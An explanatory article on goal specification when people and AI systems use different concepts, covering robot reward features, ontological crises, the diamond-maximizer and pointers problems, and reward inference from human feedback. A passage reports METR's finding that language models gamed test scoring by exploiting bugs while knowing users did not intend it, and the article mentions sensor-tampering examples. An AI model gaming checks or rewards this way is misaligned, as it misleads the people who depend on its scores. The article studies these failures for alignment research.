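# Specifying Goals When People and AI Systems Use Different Concepts

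## What does it mean for a person and a machine to use different concepts?

A concept mismatch occurs when a person uses a concept that has no simple counterpart in a machine's internal description of the world, or the reverse. This causes trouble because people state goals in their own concepts, while a machine can act only on what it represents. Researchers have encountered the problem in robot learning, automated planning, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models) and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

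In one example, a robot arm carries a full cup of coffee across a desk to its owner. An open laptop lies on the direct route, and the owner wants it to stay dry. The robot's software computes only the length of the path and the angle of the cup, so the arm holds the cup level and takes the shortest route, straight over the keyboard. The delivery is perfect by both measures. Roboticists have used variants of this example for years; this one is closest to the version in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper on correcting robots in plain language.

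The state is the complete condition of the scene at one moment, including the arm, the cup, the laptop and the phone under the newspaper. Neither the owner nor the robot has access to all of it. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) models both as working from observations, which for a robot might be camera images and joint angles. Each turns its observations into a representation, the form in which it encodes its situation. The coffee robot's representation is a list of two numbers. The owner's is much richer and mostly unknown, but it includes how near the coffee is to anything a spill would ruin.

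A feature is a function that gives each state a number, such as the cup's angle. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that computed another feature, max(0, L − d), where d is the cup's distance to the laptop and L is the radius of an imaginary sphere around the laptop. The value is zero outside the sphere and grows as the cup gets closer to the laptop inside it. A concept is a category or quantity that an agent uses to sort situations, such as "near the electronics", and features are one way for a machine to hold concepts. An agent's ontology is its whole stock of concepts. The robot's ontology includes length and tilt, but not the spills and warranties in its owner's ontology.

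A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, here the next joint movement. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states. A reward function scores states or actions. Designers often build it as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …, where each φ is a feature and each θ is its weight. The return is the total reward over the trajectory.

Suppose, for example, that the direct route is 1.0 metre long and a detour around the laptop is 1.4 metres, with the cup level on both. At a weight of −1 per metre, the direct route has a return of −1.0 and the detour −1.4, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. Changing the weights cannot sensibly fix this, because the detour wins only if longer paths earn points, and then the robot will wander on every errand. If we add the laptop feature with a weight of −2, and it sums to 0.6 over the direct route and zero over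 the detour, the returns become −2.2 and −1.4, and the robot takes the detour.

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function. Some versions, including the one in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), add a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return. The mathematics takes the set of states as given, so an MDP can be solved even if its states don't represent the laptop.

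How simple does a "simple counterpart" have to be? In their 2024 paper Bobu and colleagues propose a measure. Write φ_R for the robot's representation and φ_H for the person's, each computed from that party's own observations. The alignment between them is

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R)

The sum runs over situations. F is the linear map that best turns the robot's representation into the person's, and the last term is a penalty on the number of dimensions that the robot uses. The coffee robot scores badly because a desk with a laptop on the route and a bare desk can give it the same two numbers, and no map can turn identical inputs into different outputs. Raw camera images include the laptop, but they fail because no weighted sum of pixel values gives the distance to the nearest electronic device, and learning a complicated function that does would take a great many examples.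 A machine can therefore have the information and still lack the concept. Restricting F to linear maps is a convenient stand-in for requiring low complexity, and a different cut-off would change whether the machine counts as having the concept in some cases.

A mismatch can also arise because the person lacks a concept. Rane and colleagues imagine someone who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road, unaware that it is a bike lane. An observer that assumes the person knows about bike lanes will infer that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

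### Ways to convey a goal

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts most ways of conveying a goal into one form. It treats whatever the person does as a choice c from a set of options, and a grounding function ψ (unrelated to the alignment score above) links each option to the robot trajectories it stands for. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β·r(ψ(c))), where r is the return that the person intends and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In practice, a robot usually has to build its candidates for r from its own features, which introduces assumptions that it shares the person's concepts.

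- The owner can write the reward function herself. She then needs a term for everything she cares about, in quantities that the robot already computes, and the coffee robot offers her no term for electronics. Jeon and colleagues would treat even an expert's formula as a proxy: evidence about the intended reward, trustworthy in the training environments and less so elsewhere.
- She can demonstrate, guiding the arm around the laptop by hand. This looks free of assumptions because no words change hands. It isn't. Her movements depend on her representation, and the robot interprets them through its own. Bobu and colleagues point out that imitation learning, which copies her actions, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from them, both presuppose that the robot's representation captures what matters to her.
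- She can correct the robot by pushing the arm aside in the middle of a delivery. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, the robot bends its planned path smoothly through the point to which she pushed it and treats the result as an improvement. Her push may alter length, tilt and distance to the laptop all at once, and the robot can credit the improvement only to features it has.
- She can compare two paths and pick one. With a weighted-sum reward, each answer rules out half of the possible weightings. But if both paths have the same length and tilt, every reward function that the coffee robot can express scores them equally. The formula then gives each answer a probability of one half whatever the weights, and her choice carries no information.
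- She can give a planning program a symbolic goal, such as delivered(coffee) and not near(cup, electronics). These symbols are predicates, true or false of any state. The method assumes that the machine has a test for each predicate and that the test agrees with her judgement. Linking symbols to the things they stand for is the symbol grounding problem.
- She can say "keep the coffee away from the electronics". The robot must then work out which trajectories are consistent with the sentence, so it needs a concept of electronics that draws the line where hers does. What she gains is precision about the reason. A detour on its own might concern the laptop, the bowl beside it or nothing in particular, and the sentence settles which.

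People also convey goals without meaning to. Jeon and colleagues use the same scheme to interpret someone switching a robot off, and even the state of a room, since shoes in a neat row are evidence that somebody wanted them that way.

Most people now use plain language with AI systems, which makes a mismatch easy to miss because two parties can share a word without sharing a concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) takes the general argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a passing stage in a rabbit's existence, and the speaker's behaviour fits all three. The paper also gives an everyday example, in which a young child watches someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short wide glass and a tall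 thin one, and insists that the tall glass holds more. An adult who also knows the word "more" disagrees, so the two would struggle to agree on how to divide juice fairly.

Quine's argument proves less about machines than it may seem to, because it also applies to people, who still understand one another well enough to order coffee. According to Rane and colleagues, having similar senses and similar lives helps people do this. Finding out how much of that a particular machine shares requires testing it.

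### Four faults of a feature set

The first three faults below come from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, which introduces FLEX, a system that edits a robot's features in response to typed corrections.

A feature set can lack a relevant feature, as the coffee robot's does. The robot arm in the 2020 work by Bobu and colleagues had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and closeness to the laptop. In one simulated case, the arm received a flawless demonstration of keeping a cup away from a person's body, but it had no feature for closeness to the body. It assigned almost equal probability to every possible weighting of its features, so it could not infer what the demonstration was for.

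A missing feature is easy to confuse with a feature whose weight is unknown. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a demonstrator so focused on keeping the cup upright that the distance to the laptop varies from one run to the next. The robot computes that distance, but it cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just attending to something else. So it says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations. The coffee robot cannot ask this, because it has no feature for distance to the laptop.

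A feature set can also track something irrelevant. Suppose the robot measures the distance to a wooden bowl, and the bowl happens to stand next to the laptop during every demonstration. Distance to the bowl then explains the detours just as well as distance to the laptop. If someone later moves the bowl, the robot may steer around it and carry the coffee over the laptop. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

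A feature can also be at the wrong level of generality. If a robot has a feature for laptops but its owner means electronics, it behaves well until there is a phone on the desk. This can be harder to notice than a missing feature, because "laptop" and "electronics" have the same value when the only device on the desk is a laptop, and no demonstration at that desk can distinguish them. A feature can also be too broad. A robot that keeps its cup away from all objects will never set it down on the coaster. Errors of this kind can be fatal. Rane and colleagues attribute the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber to the system's lack of a concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. In effect, the system's concept of a pedestrian was too narrow.

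Anyone able to compare the robot's features with the owner's concepts could find these three faults today. A fourth may not show up in such a comparison, because the concept fits every situation so far and fails only in a new one. Suppose the robot has a good feature for electronics, and the owner then buys a heated mug with a circuit board in its base. Until now, "contains circuits" and "liquid will ruin it" picked out the same objects on this desk. The mug contains circuits but is made to hold liquid, so under the first definition the robot must keep the coffee away from it. A concept can also stop referring to anything on the desk, as when the robot recognises the laptop by its entry in a list of household devices and the owner replaces the laptop without updating the list.

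Human concepts do this too. Rane and colleagues note that the word "atom" comes from the Greek for "indivisible", and that physicists kept the word after they gave up the idea that atoms were indivisible. In the case of the heated mug, the owner can probably say at once what she meant. In stranger cases she may have no answer ready, and collecting more feedback from her will not help until she decides.

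### Goals wrongly stated and goals not pursued

The laptop can get wet even when the robot and its owner share the relevant concepts. The robot may have a good feature for electronics, but the owner may have set the penalty so low that saving ten centimetres of path outweighs it. In that case, she has misstated her goal in shared concepts. One way to check is to keep the features fixed and change the reward. If some version of the reward produces the right behaviour in both new and old situations, no concept was missing.

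The check sometimes gives a different answer from the one researchers have given. In a well-known example, a cleaning robot is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects off the floor, and its best policy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. Bobu and colleagues count this as a failure of representation, because the reward depends on the amount collected and leaves out such things as not adding dust to the floor. They are right if the robot can measure only the amount collected. But if it could also measure the dust still on the floor, it would go on dumping and sweeping under the same reward, and its designer could fix the problem by writing a better formula. The same behaviour can come from missing features or a badly written formula, and one has to look at the robot's features to know which.

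A system can also have the concept, receive a correct statement of the goal and still act against it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR reported that language models from several developers had obtained impossibly high scores on test tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, and showed awareness that their behaviour was not what users intended. METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted but seemed to be misaligned with users' goals.

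Some of this evidence is the models' own words, so the caution about shared words applies here too. A model might use "cheating" for a slightly different set of acts than its users do. This doubt seems small for the cases METR describes, because almost anyone would call exploiting a bug in the scoring code cheating. Teaching such a model a better concept of cheating would probably change little, because the problem is which actions it takes given the concepts it already has.

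## What becomes of a goal when the machine's picture of the world changes?

The coffee robot had a fixed set of features, but a machine that keeps learning may replace its whole representation after someone has given it a goal. The goal may then refer to things that the new representation leaves out. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers have written the goal as a utility function, which gives every state of the agent's model a number for how desirable it is. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the function takes moving atoms as its input. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and the model may not include them, which would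 leave the function without an input.

A programmer could avoid the crisis by scoring the agent's sensor readings, which keep their form when the model changes. De Blanc objects that readings are only a proxy for what we want in the world, and that an agent may tamper with them. Nate Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes an agent that is rewarded for smiling faces in its video feed and can earn the reward by keeping a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes instead to score whatever objects in the learned model match a specification. The programmer must then write a specification that will fit a model nobody has seen yet. De Blanc tried to compute a match between the old and new models from the models themselves.

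### Matching one model to another

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading whose probabilities depend only on that state. A transition table T for each action and a single table A of reading probabilities describe the whole model. The old and new models must have the same actions and readings, but they can have different numbers of states.

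1. Start with a utility function U on the states of the old model.
2. Look for a map P that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a map Q that goes the other way. (De Blanc writes φ and φ⁻¹, although Q need not be a true inverse.)
3. Test the pair by simulation. To predict an action in the new model, translate the starting state with P, apply the old transition table, and translate the result back with Q. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the sensor readings as well.
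4. Keep the pair with the smallest total discrepancy. The utility of a new state is the average of U over the old states to which P sends it.

With 0 for the old model, 1 for the new one and x for the actions, the quantity to minimise is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ Q T₀ˣ P) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀P) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ P T₁ˣ Q) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁Q)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another, summed over the starting states. (This follows the paper's prose. Its printed formula multiplies the reading tables by both maps, and the table sizes don't allow that.)

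In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search from random starting maps, and the best of ten runs gave the map in the first two columns below. The third column shows the original goal translated through this map, and the fourth shows the same for a different goal, standing on old square 3.

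| New square | Old square under P | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the original goal, so the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor. The simulation behind the translation is less accurate. Suppose the agent steps right from the middle of the five squares. P translates the middle square to old squares 2 and 3 in about equal parts, a step right leads to old squares 3 and 4, and Q spreads the result over several new squares. New square 4, where the agent actually ends up, gets a probability of only 0.36. When the true outcome is certain, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the translation gave it, so this step adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.02.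 A step right from new square 4 translates nearly perfectly and adds almost nothing.

The agent's choices become arbitrary on the middle square. Suppose its goal was old square 3, and it is offered a gamble that moves it to new square 4 or new square 1 with equal chances. The gamble is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 0.496, so it gambles. In the mirror image of this situation, the goal was old square 2 and the gamble leads to new square 2 or new square 5. Staying is now worth 0.503, so the agent stays. Its behavior differs only because the hill-climbing run put one value slightly below 0.5 and the other slightly above. The search also has several local optima, so another run may stop at a different map.

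A worse failure can occur with a coin in a sealed box. The agent's goal is for the coin to lie heads up. It can turn the coin over or leave it alone, but no sensor can detect which side is up. The new model has the same two states under different names. One pair of maps between the models matches heads with heads, and another pair swaps heads and tails. Both pairs reproduce every transition and sensor reading exactly, so both have a discrepancy of zero. If the search happens to find the second pair, an agent that correctly believes the coin lies heads up will turn it over. This follows from de Blanc's requirement that only the structure of the models should matter, not the labels on their states, because when two states play the same structural role, only their labels distinguish the good one from the bad one.

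De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies. He hoped that programmers would run such a translation in advance for every ontology the agent might adopt, so that the agent would never be without a goal. His guiding idea is that the map between two nearly identical models should nearly preserve their structure. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) points out that much work remains on which changes to a model leave its answers unchanged. The corridor is also an easy case, because the new model adds only one more square of a familiar kind. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that changes of ontology pose many problems, which vary in difficulty and need different methods.

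### Diamonds after nuclear physics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, posed the problem with a goal that looks easy to define. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, describes an agent with unlimited computing power that is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond here means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

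The programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model. The second problem arises even for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that might be producing its sensor readings. A program that perfectly predicts the images from AIXI's webcam might contain a simulation of every atom in the room, but nobody would know the simulation's format or how to count the diamonds in it.

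One approach is to fix the format of the agent's world model. Suppose the agent considers only universes made of classical atoms, and represents every carbon atom as an object of type 6. The utility function then counts the type 6 objects attached to exactly four others of the same type. This works until the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, which no simple universe of classical atoms produces. The agent's simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond in the outer universe that contains this computer, and it's hard to say what it would do in ours as a result.

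*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers an agent that can adopt nuclear physics as its model of the world. Its programmers labelled training examples by counting bound carbon atoms, and hard-coded a tool that finds atoms in the agent's first model. The new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool finds no atoms in it. Every outcome therefore gets the same score under the theory the agent believes, so its choices depend on the tiny probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere.

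Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that atoms are fundamental, and its goal counts diamond only if they are. Plan A makes a tonne of diamond by a process that works only if nuclear physics is true. Plan B makes a gram and works only if atoms are fundamental. Plan A's expected score is zero and plan B's is a millionth of a gram, so the agent picks plan B.

Anyone who has taken chemistry knows to identify carbon atoms with the nuclei that have six protons. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding, and according to the Arbital entry there is no candidate formula for it. De Blanc's method is arguably one, though nobody could run it on a model of physics. Soares suggests keeping the labelled examples and working out again what the labels described each time the model improves. He found the idea promising but far from ready, partly because people seldom think about things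 at the level of atoms. An engineer thinks about an aeroplane in terms of wings when studying lift, and in terms of atoms when studying corrosion. Soares expected that any method for finding what a label refers to would need models with several such levels. The problem could also arise long before an agent discovers new particles, since according to Arbital it is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds much sooner.

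Rebinding can also raise questions that didn't arise under the old goal. Does carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, count toward the goal? Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons in its definition, but a programmer who had never heard of neutrons could not have written that clause. Yudkowsky compares the question with whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we know that minds have parts, we have to decide how much we care about a creature with some of them, and we can't decide that from brain anatomy alone. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its concept of a programmer also depends on carbon atoms, it may no longer be able to find them.

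Some researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (training models to report what they know) hope to learn the translation automatically from answers to purely factual questions. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the question of where the information about human values would come from, if the right translation depends on those values but the questions are only about facts.

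### Rescuing the old goal

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, when X turns out to consist of Y, Y should take the place that X had in our values. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this default, they would conclude that warm water has what they wanted all along and that they now know what heat is made of, rather than decide that heat doesn't exist and despair.

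According to the entry, this is a recommendation about what to value, and logic doesn't require anyone to follow it. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that cares about moving particles. The recommendation is for people who are still confused and want to know which of the two to become. It doesn't include a procedure for finding Y in a new model, so a machine would still need something like de Blanc's map or Soares's rebinding.

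The rule is also easiest to follow when the old concept matches exactly one thing in the new picture. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, they would find two different physical causes and have to decide whether to value both. If they had built a moral theory around caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat was, the nearest real thing might be electricity, but that would be no reason to start valuing electricity. The entry proposes going back to the feeling that came before the theory and mapping that onto the new physics. It leaves open which explicit beliefs to keep when doing this.

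People disagree about how much this freedom matters. One commenter on *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* argues that changes of ontology don't harm values, because we still valued people after we learned that they are collections of atoms. Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives a counterexample. Two people believe that coercion is wrong, and both come to see a mind as a group of parts that put pressure on one another. One decides that the rule covers only coercion of other people, while the other decides that it's also wrong to use guilt to motivate oneself. They began with nearly the same values and learned the same thing, so the rescue rule alone doesn't determine which of them made the mistake. Both examples seem right, and Stuart Armstrong, interviewed for AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), treats them as ends of a range. He says that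 a car with a new coat of paint is plainly still a car, but that it can be unclear what to do after an extreme change of ontology.

### The pointers problem

The mismatch that arises when an agent changes its own model can also arise between two agents with different models. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, called this the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He represents a person as a textbook decision-maker with a causal model of the world and a utility function. Most variables in the model are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. Trees and other people's moods are examples. Wentworth asks which variables in another model, if any, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means here. His argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

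He begins from the claim that people care about the world, not only about their own estimate of it. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even though they may never find out. The claim is hard to deny, since few people would want an AI system to fake a letter from the friend. But it matters less for many everyday goals, such as keeping the laptop dry, because the owner will soon find out whether it is wet.

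People care about latent variables in their models of the world, meaning things they infer, such as whether a smile is sincere. Commenters on a follow-up essay by Abram Demski object that people don't have utility functions. That's a fair complaint about the formalism, but the argument requires only that people care about things they infer, and people with inconsistent preferences do that too.

The third premise is that some of these variables have no counterpart elsewhere. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy, and that the person's beliefs may already settle what to do on learning that ghosts don't exist. He therefore gives a harder case, in which a woman is honest and doesn't kill her relatives because of her ancestors' ghosts. On learning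 that there are none, she might keep the rules and drop the reason, drop both, or try to work out which rules she would have adopted anyway. She doesn't trust her first reaction, and she couldn't identify the right one by translating between two models.

One commenter doubts that many people's love of their family depends on a belief in ghosts, which seems correct. Demski's other example, depression, is more realistic. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single condition behind them. An AI system might model each problem in detail but have no variable for depression, even though depression is what the person it serves wants to be rid of. Wentworth accepts that some concepts are safe. Trees, for example, are a repeating pattern that an alien with a very different model could still find useful to notice. How many human concepts are like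 trees is an empirical question, which Wentworth later pursued through the idea of natural latents.

According to the last premise, the AI system will predict badly if it reasons with the person's model, but the person's utility function may be undefined if the system reasons with its own. This leaves out a third option, in which the system predicts with its own model and uses a translation to evaluate the results, as de Blanc's agent does. We would still need to know what makes a translation correct, and the example of the coin in the box shows that fitting the two models to each other isn't enough.

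Demski would rather let the person's own standards decide. A patient can come to believe that a brilliant psychiatrist judges her depression better than she does, even if she can't follow the psychiatrist's theory. An AI system could aim to earn the same trust, with estimates that track the truth about her depression by her own standards. The estimates must track more than her opinion, because otherwise the system could succeed by fooling her. A reviewer commenting under Wentworth's essay adds that people are learners who consider many hypotheses about the world instead of holding one fixed model. The reviewer sketches a formal agent in which every hypothesis includes its own map back to a basic model, where the utility function is defined. This resembles de Blanc's construction, except that the maps are part of the agent's beliefs from the start. Someone still has to specify the maps, but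 nobody has to search for a best fit afterwards.

Wentworth also argues that watching people cannot settle the matter, because their choices reveal nothing about how they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect. De Font-Reaulx (2025) answers in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that human values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some of them from others. A system could perhaps infer in this way how much a stranger's happiness matters to someone, but it would still need to know what in its own model counts as happiness.

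### Goals learned from data

The diamond agent looks dated because developers now train systems on text and human feedback, and nobody writes a utility function over type-6 objects. Commenters on the Arbital entry made this objection before language models were common. They argued that the difficulty comes from the example, which tempts people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. In their view, whatever process first taught a system what a programmer is should also teach it what a programmer is under new physics. The objection succeeds against the hard-coded versions. A language model that has read chemistry textbooks already connects diamond with carbon and carbon with six protons.

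The usual reply is that a learned goal also refers to things through some representation. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's behaviour. So a developer can't avoid the problem by saying that such a system has no model. But the theorem doesn't cover how a goal attaches to the model, or whether the goal changes when the model improves.

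A small version of this problem can arise in ordinary engineering. Suppose the coffee robot recognises electronics with a classifier, a weighted sum of 512 numbers that a vision network computes from each camera image. When its engineers install a better network, the 512 numbers stand for different things, and the old weights no longer identify electronics. The engineers retrain the classifier on the old labelled photographs, which is Soares's proposal on a small scale. This works because the photographs don't depend on either network.

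But the photographs were taken before the owner bought her heated mug, so they fit "contains circuits" and "liquid will ruin it" equally well. The classifier may have learned "liquid will ruin it" with the old network and may learn "contains circuits" with the new one, while still labeling every photograph correctly. The robot would pass all its tests and then refuse to pour coffee into the mug.

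## What goes wrong when a machine reads human feedback in its own terms?

Feedback can mislead a robot even if nobody's concepts change. The owner judges the robot's behaviour using her own representation, but the robot interprets her judgement as if she had used the robot's. Bobu and colleagues formalise this in their 2024 paper on aligning representations. The owner's representation φ_H transforms her observations o_H, and she scores the result with a reward r_H(φ_H(o_H)). The robot receives only her feedback. It looks for a reward over its own representation, r_θ(φ_R(o_R)), that explains her feedback, and acts to maximise that reward. If φ_R omits something in φ_H, the robot may find a reward that fits the feedback but is still wrong.

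Bobu and colleagues base their alignment score, given earlier, on four requirements. The robot's representation should capture everything relevant to the task, and the squared error measures how far it falls short. It should leave out irrelevant details, which invite spurious correlations, so each dimension adds a penalty λ. The robot should be able to recover the person's representation from its own with little human effort, which is why the map F between them has to be linear. People should also be able to understand the robot's representation. The formula has no term for this, but they argue that it follows almost automatically, since a robot that can translate its representation into the person's can show her labelled examples.

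Suppose the coffee robot crosses two desks by the same one-metre route with its cup level. The owner's measure of closeness to the laptop sums to 0.6 on the first desk and zero on the second, which is bare. The robot's two numbers are the same on both desks, so the best map outputs 0.3 for each, and the squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Adding a laptop feature would remove this error but add a penalty of λ, so it improves the score if λ is below 0.18. A feature for closeness to a wooden bowl would improve the score equally if the bowl stood beside the laptop. The two features can score differently only if the score includes a desk where the bowl and the laptop are in different places.

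### From choices to rewards

To learn from feedback, a robot needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann or "noisily rational" model, the rule given earlier, in which an option's probability is proportional to exp(β·r(c)). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes more and more likely to choose the best option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that with two options this is the Bradley–Terry model. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a person who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best, where a larger margin means a smaller β. Of all the ways such a person might choose, the Boltzmann model has the maximum entropy, which means it assumes the least about her.

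The robot applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior belief in each candidate reward by the probability of the observed choice under that reward. If it has the wrong value for β, the person's level of rationality, it can infer the wrong reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful, because the robot then treats careless choices as strong evidence of what the person wants.

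### The robot credits the bowl

In a variant of the example, the coffee robot has a feature for closeness to the bowl, but still none for the laptop. The owner's reward is −1 per metre and −2 times closeness to the laptop. The bowl stands beside the laptop during the demonstrations, and someone later moves it next to the detour.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Length in metres | 1.0 | 1.4 |
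| Closeness to laptop | 0.6 | 0 |
| Closeness to bowl during demonstrations | 0.6 | 0 |
| Closeness to bowl after the move | 0 | 0.6 |
| Owner's return, before and after | −2.2 | −1.4 |

The robot starts with two equally likely rewards. One depends only on length, at −1 per metre. The other also gives the bowl a weight of −2. With β = 5, the robot predicts that the owner takes the detour 12% of the time under the length-only reward and 98% of the time under the bowl reward. Each detour therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the bowl reward by about 8.2. After three detours, the robot is 99.8% sure that its owner wants coffee kept away from the bowl.

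Nothing on this desk could reveal the mistake, because the bowl reward gives every route the same return as the owner does. After the move, the bowl reward scores the direct route at −1.0 and the detour at −2.6, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. The robot's remaining uncertainty doesn't help, because the length-only reward also favours the direct route. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

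That paper includes a physical version of the error. A person pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but the push also happens to bring the arm nearer the table, and it does have a feature for that. The standard learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the change in its feature:

θ′ = θ − α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path))

Here Φ is the feature total over a path, θ is a weight in a cost that the robot minimises, and α sets the size of the step. The push reduced the total distance to the table, so the rule raises the cost of that distance and the arm stays low for the rest of the task. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a real arm once per run, then recomputed what it would have learned with various features removed. Even when the arm lacked the feature that the person meant to correct, the features it did have changed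 by a noticeable amount. A robot that learned from every push would have learned something false. (They propose that the robot first estimate how well any of its features explain the push.)

### People who plan in a simpler world

The Boltzmann model treats every departure from the best action as noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes it as a model of someone's inability to optimise the true reward. But a person may choose well based on a simplified picture of the situation, and then her mistakes are systematic.

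Cognitive scientists call such a simplified picture a construal. In the theory of value-guided construal, people weigh how useful a simplification is for planning against the effort of holding it in mind. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) defines the value of a construal as its usefulness minus the number of objects in it. In an example from *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), a driver may attend only to the two cars on the road.

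In their 2023 paper, Rane and colleagues describe Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery that she can reach only by cutting through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows will infer that she prefers fast food.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward R that best explains a path ζ, given the true transition function T. Rane and colleagues also infer T̃, the transition function that the person had in mind:

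P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

They use an earlier result to limit how much ignoring the construal can cost. On the true task, the policies learned with and without it differ in value by at most

γ·|R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

where γ is the discount rate, |R|max is the largest reward in absolute value, and the last factor is the largest gap between the true and imagined transition probabilities for any action. The limit grows quickly as γ approaches 1. It says little about Alice, though. She thinks a door will stop her when it will let her through, which makes the last factor 2, its maximum. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula allows a difference of 180, but all returns lie between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20. The evidence that the error occurs has to come from the simulations.

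The scenarios used three grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks, some of which had notches that a walker could pass through. One simulated walker preferred pink but treated every block as solid. It went to pink in the one grid where it could get there without using a notch, and to yellow in the other two. The reward-only method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. In the other scenarios the two methods did about equally well.

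A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a walker picks its favourite goal nine times in ten when both seem reachable. If it saw pink as reachable in all three grids, its two trips to yellow and one to pink favour a preference for yellow by 9 to 1. If it ignores notches, only the first grid offered a choice, and its trip to pink there favours a preference for pink by 9 to 1. The walker's detours around the blocks suggest that it does ignore notches. Without the first grid, neither method could have recovered the preference, because a walker that preferred yellow would have taken the same paths in the other two.

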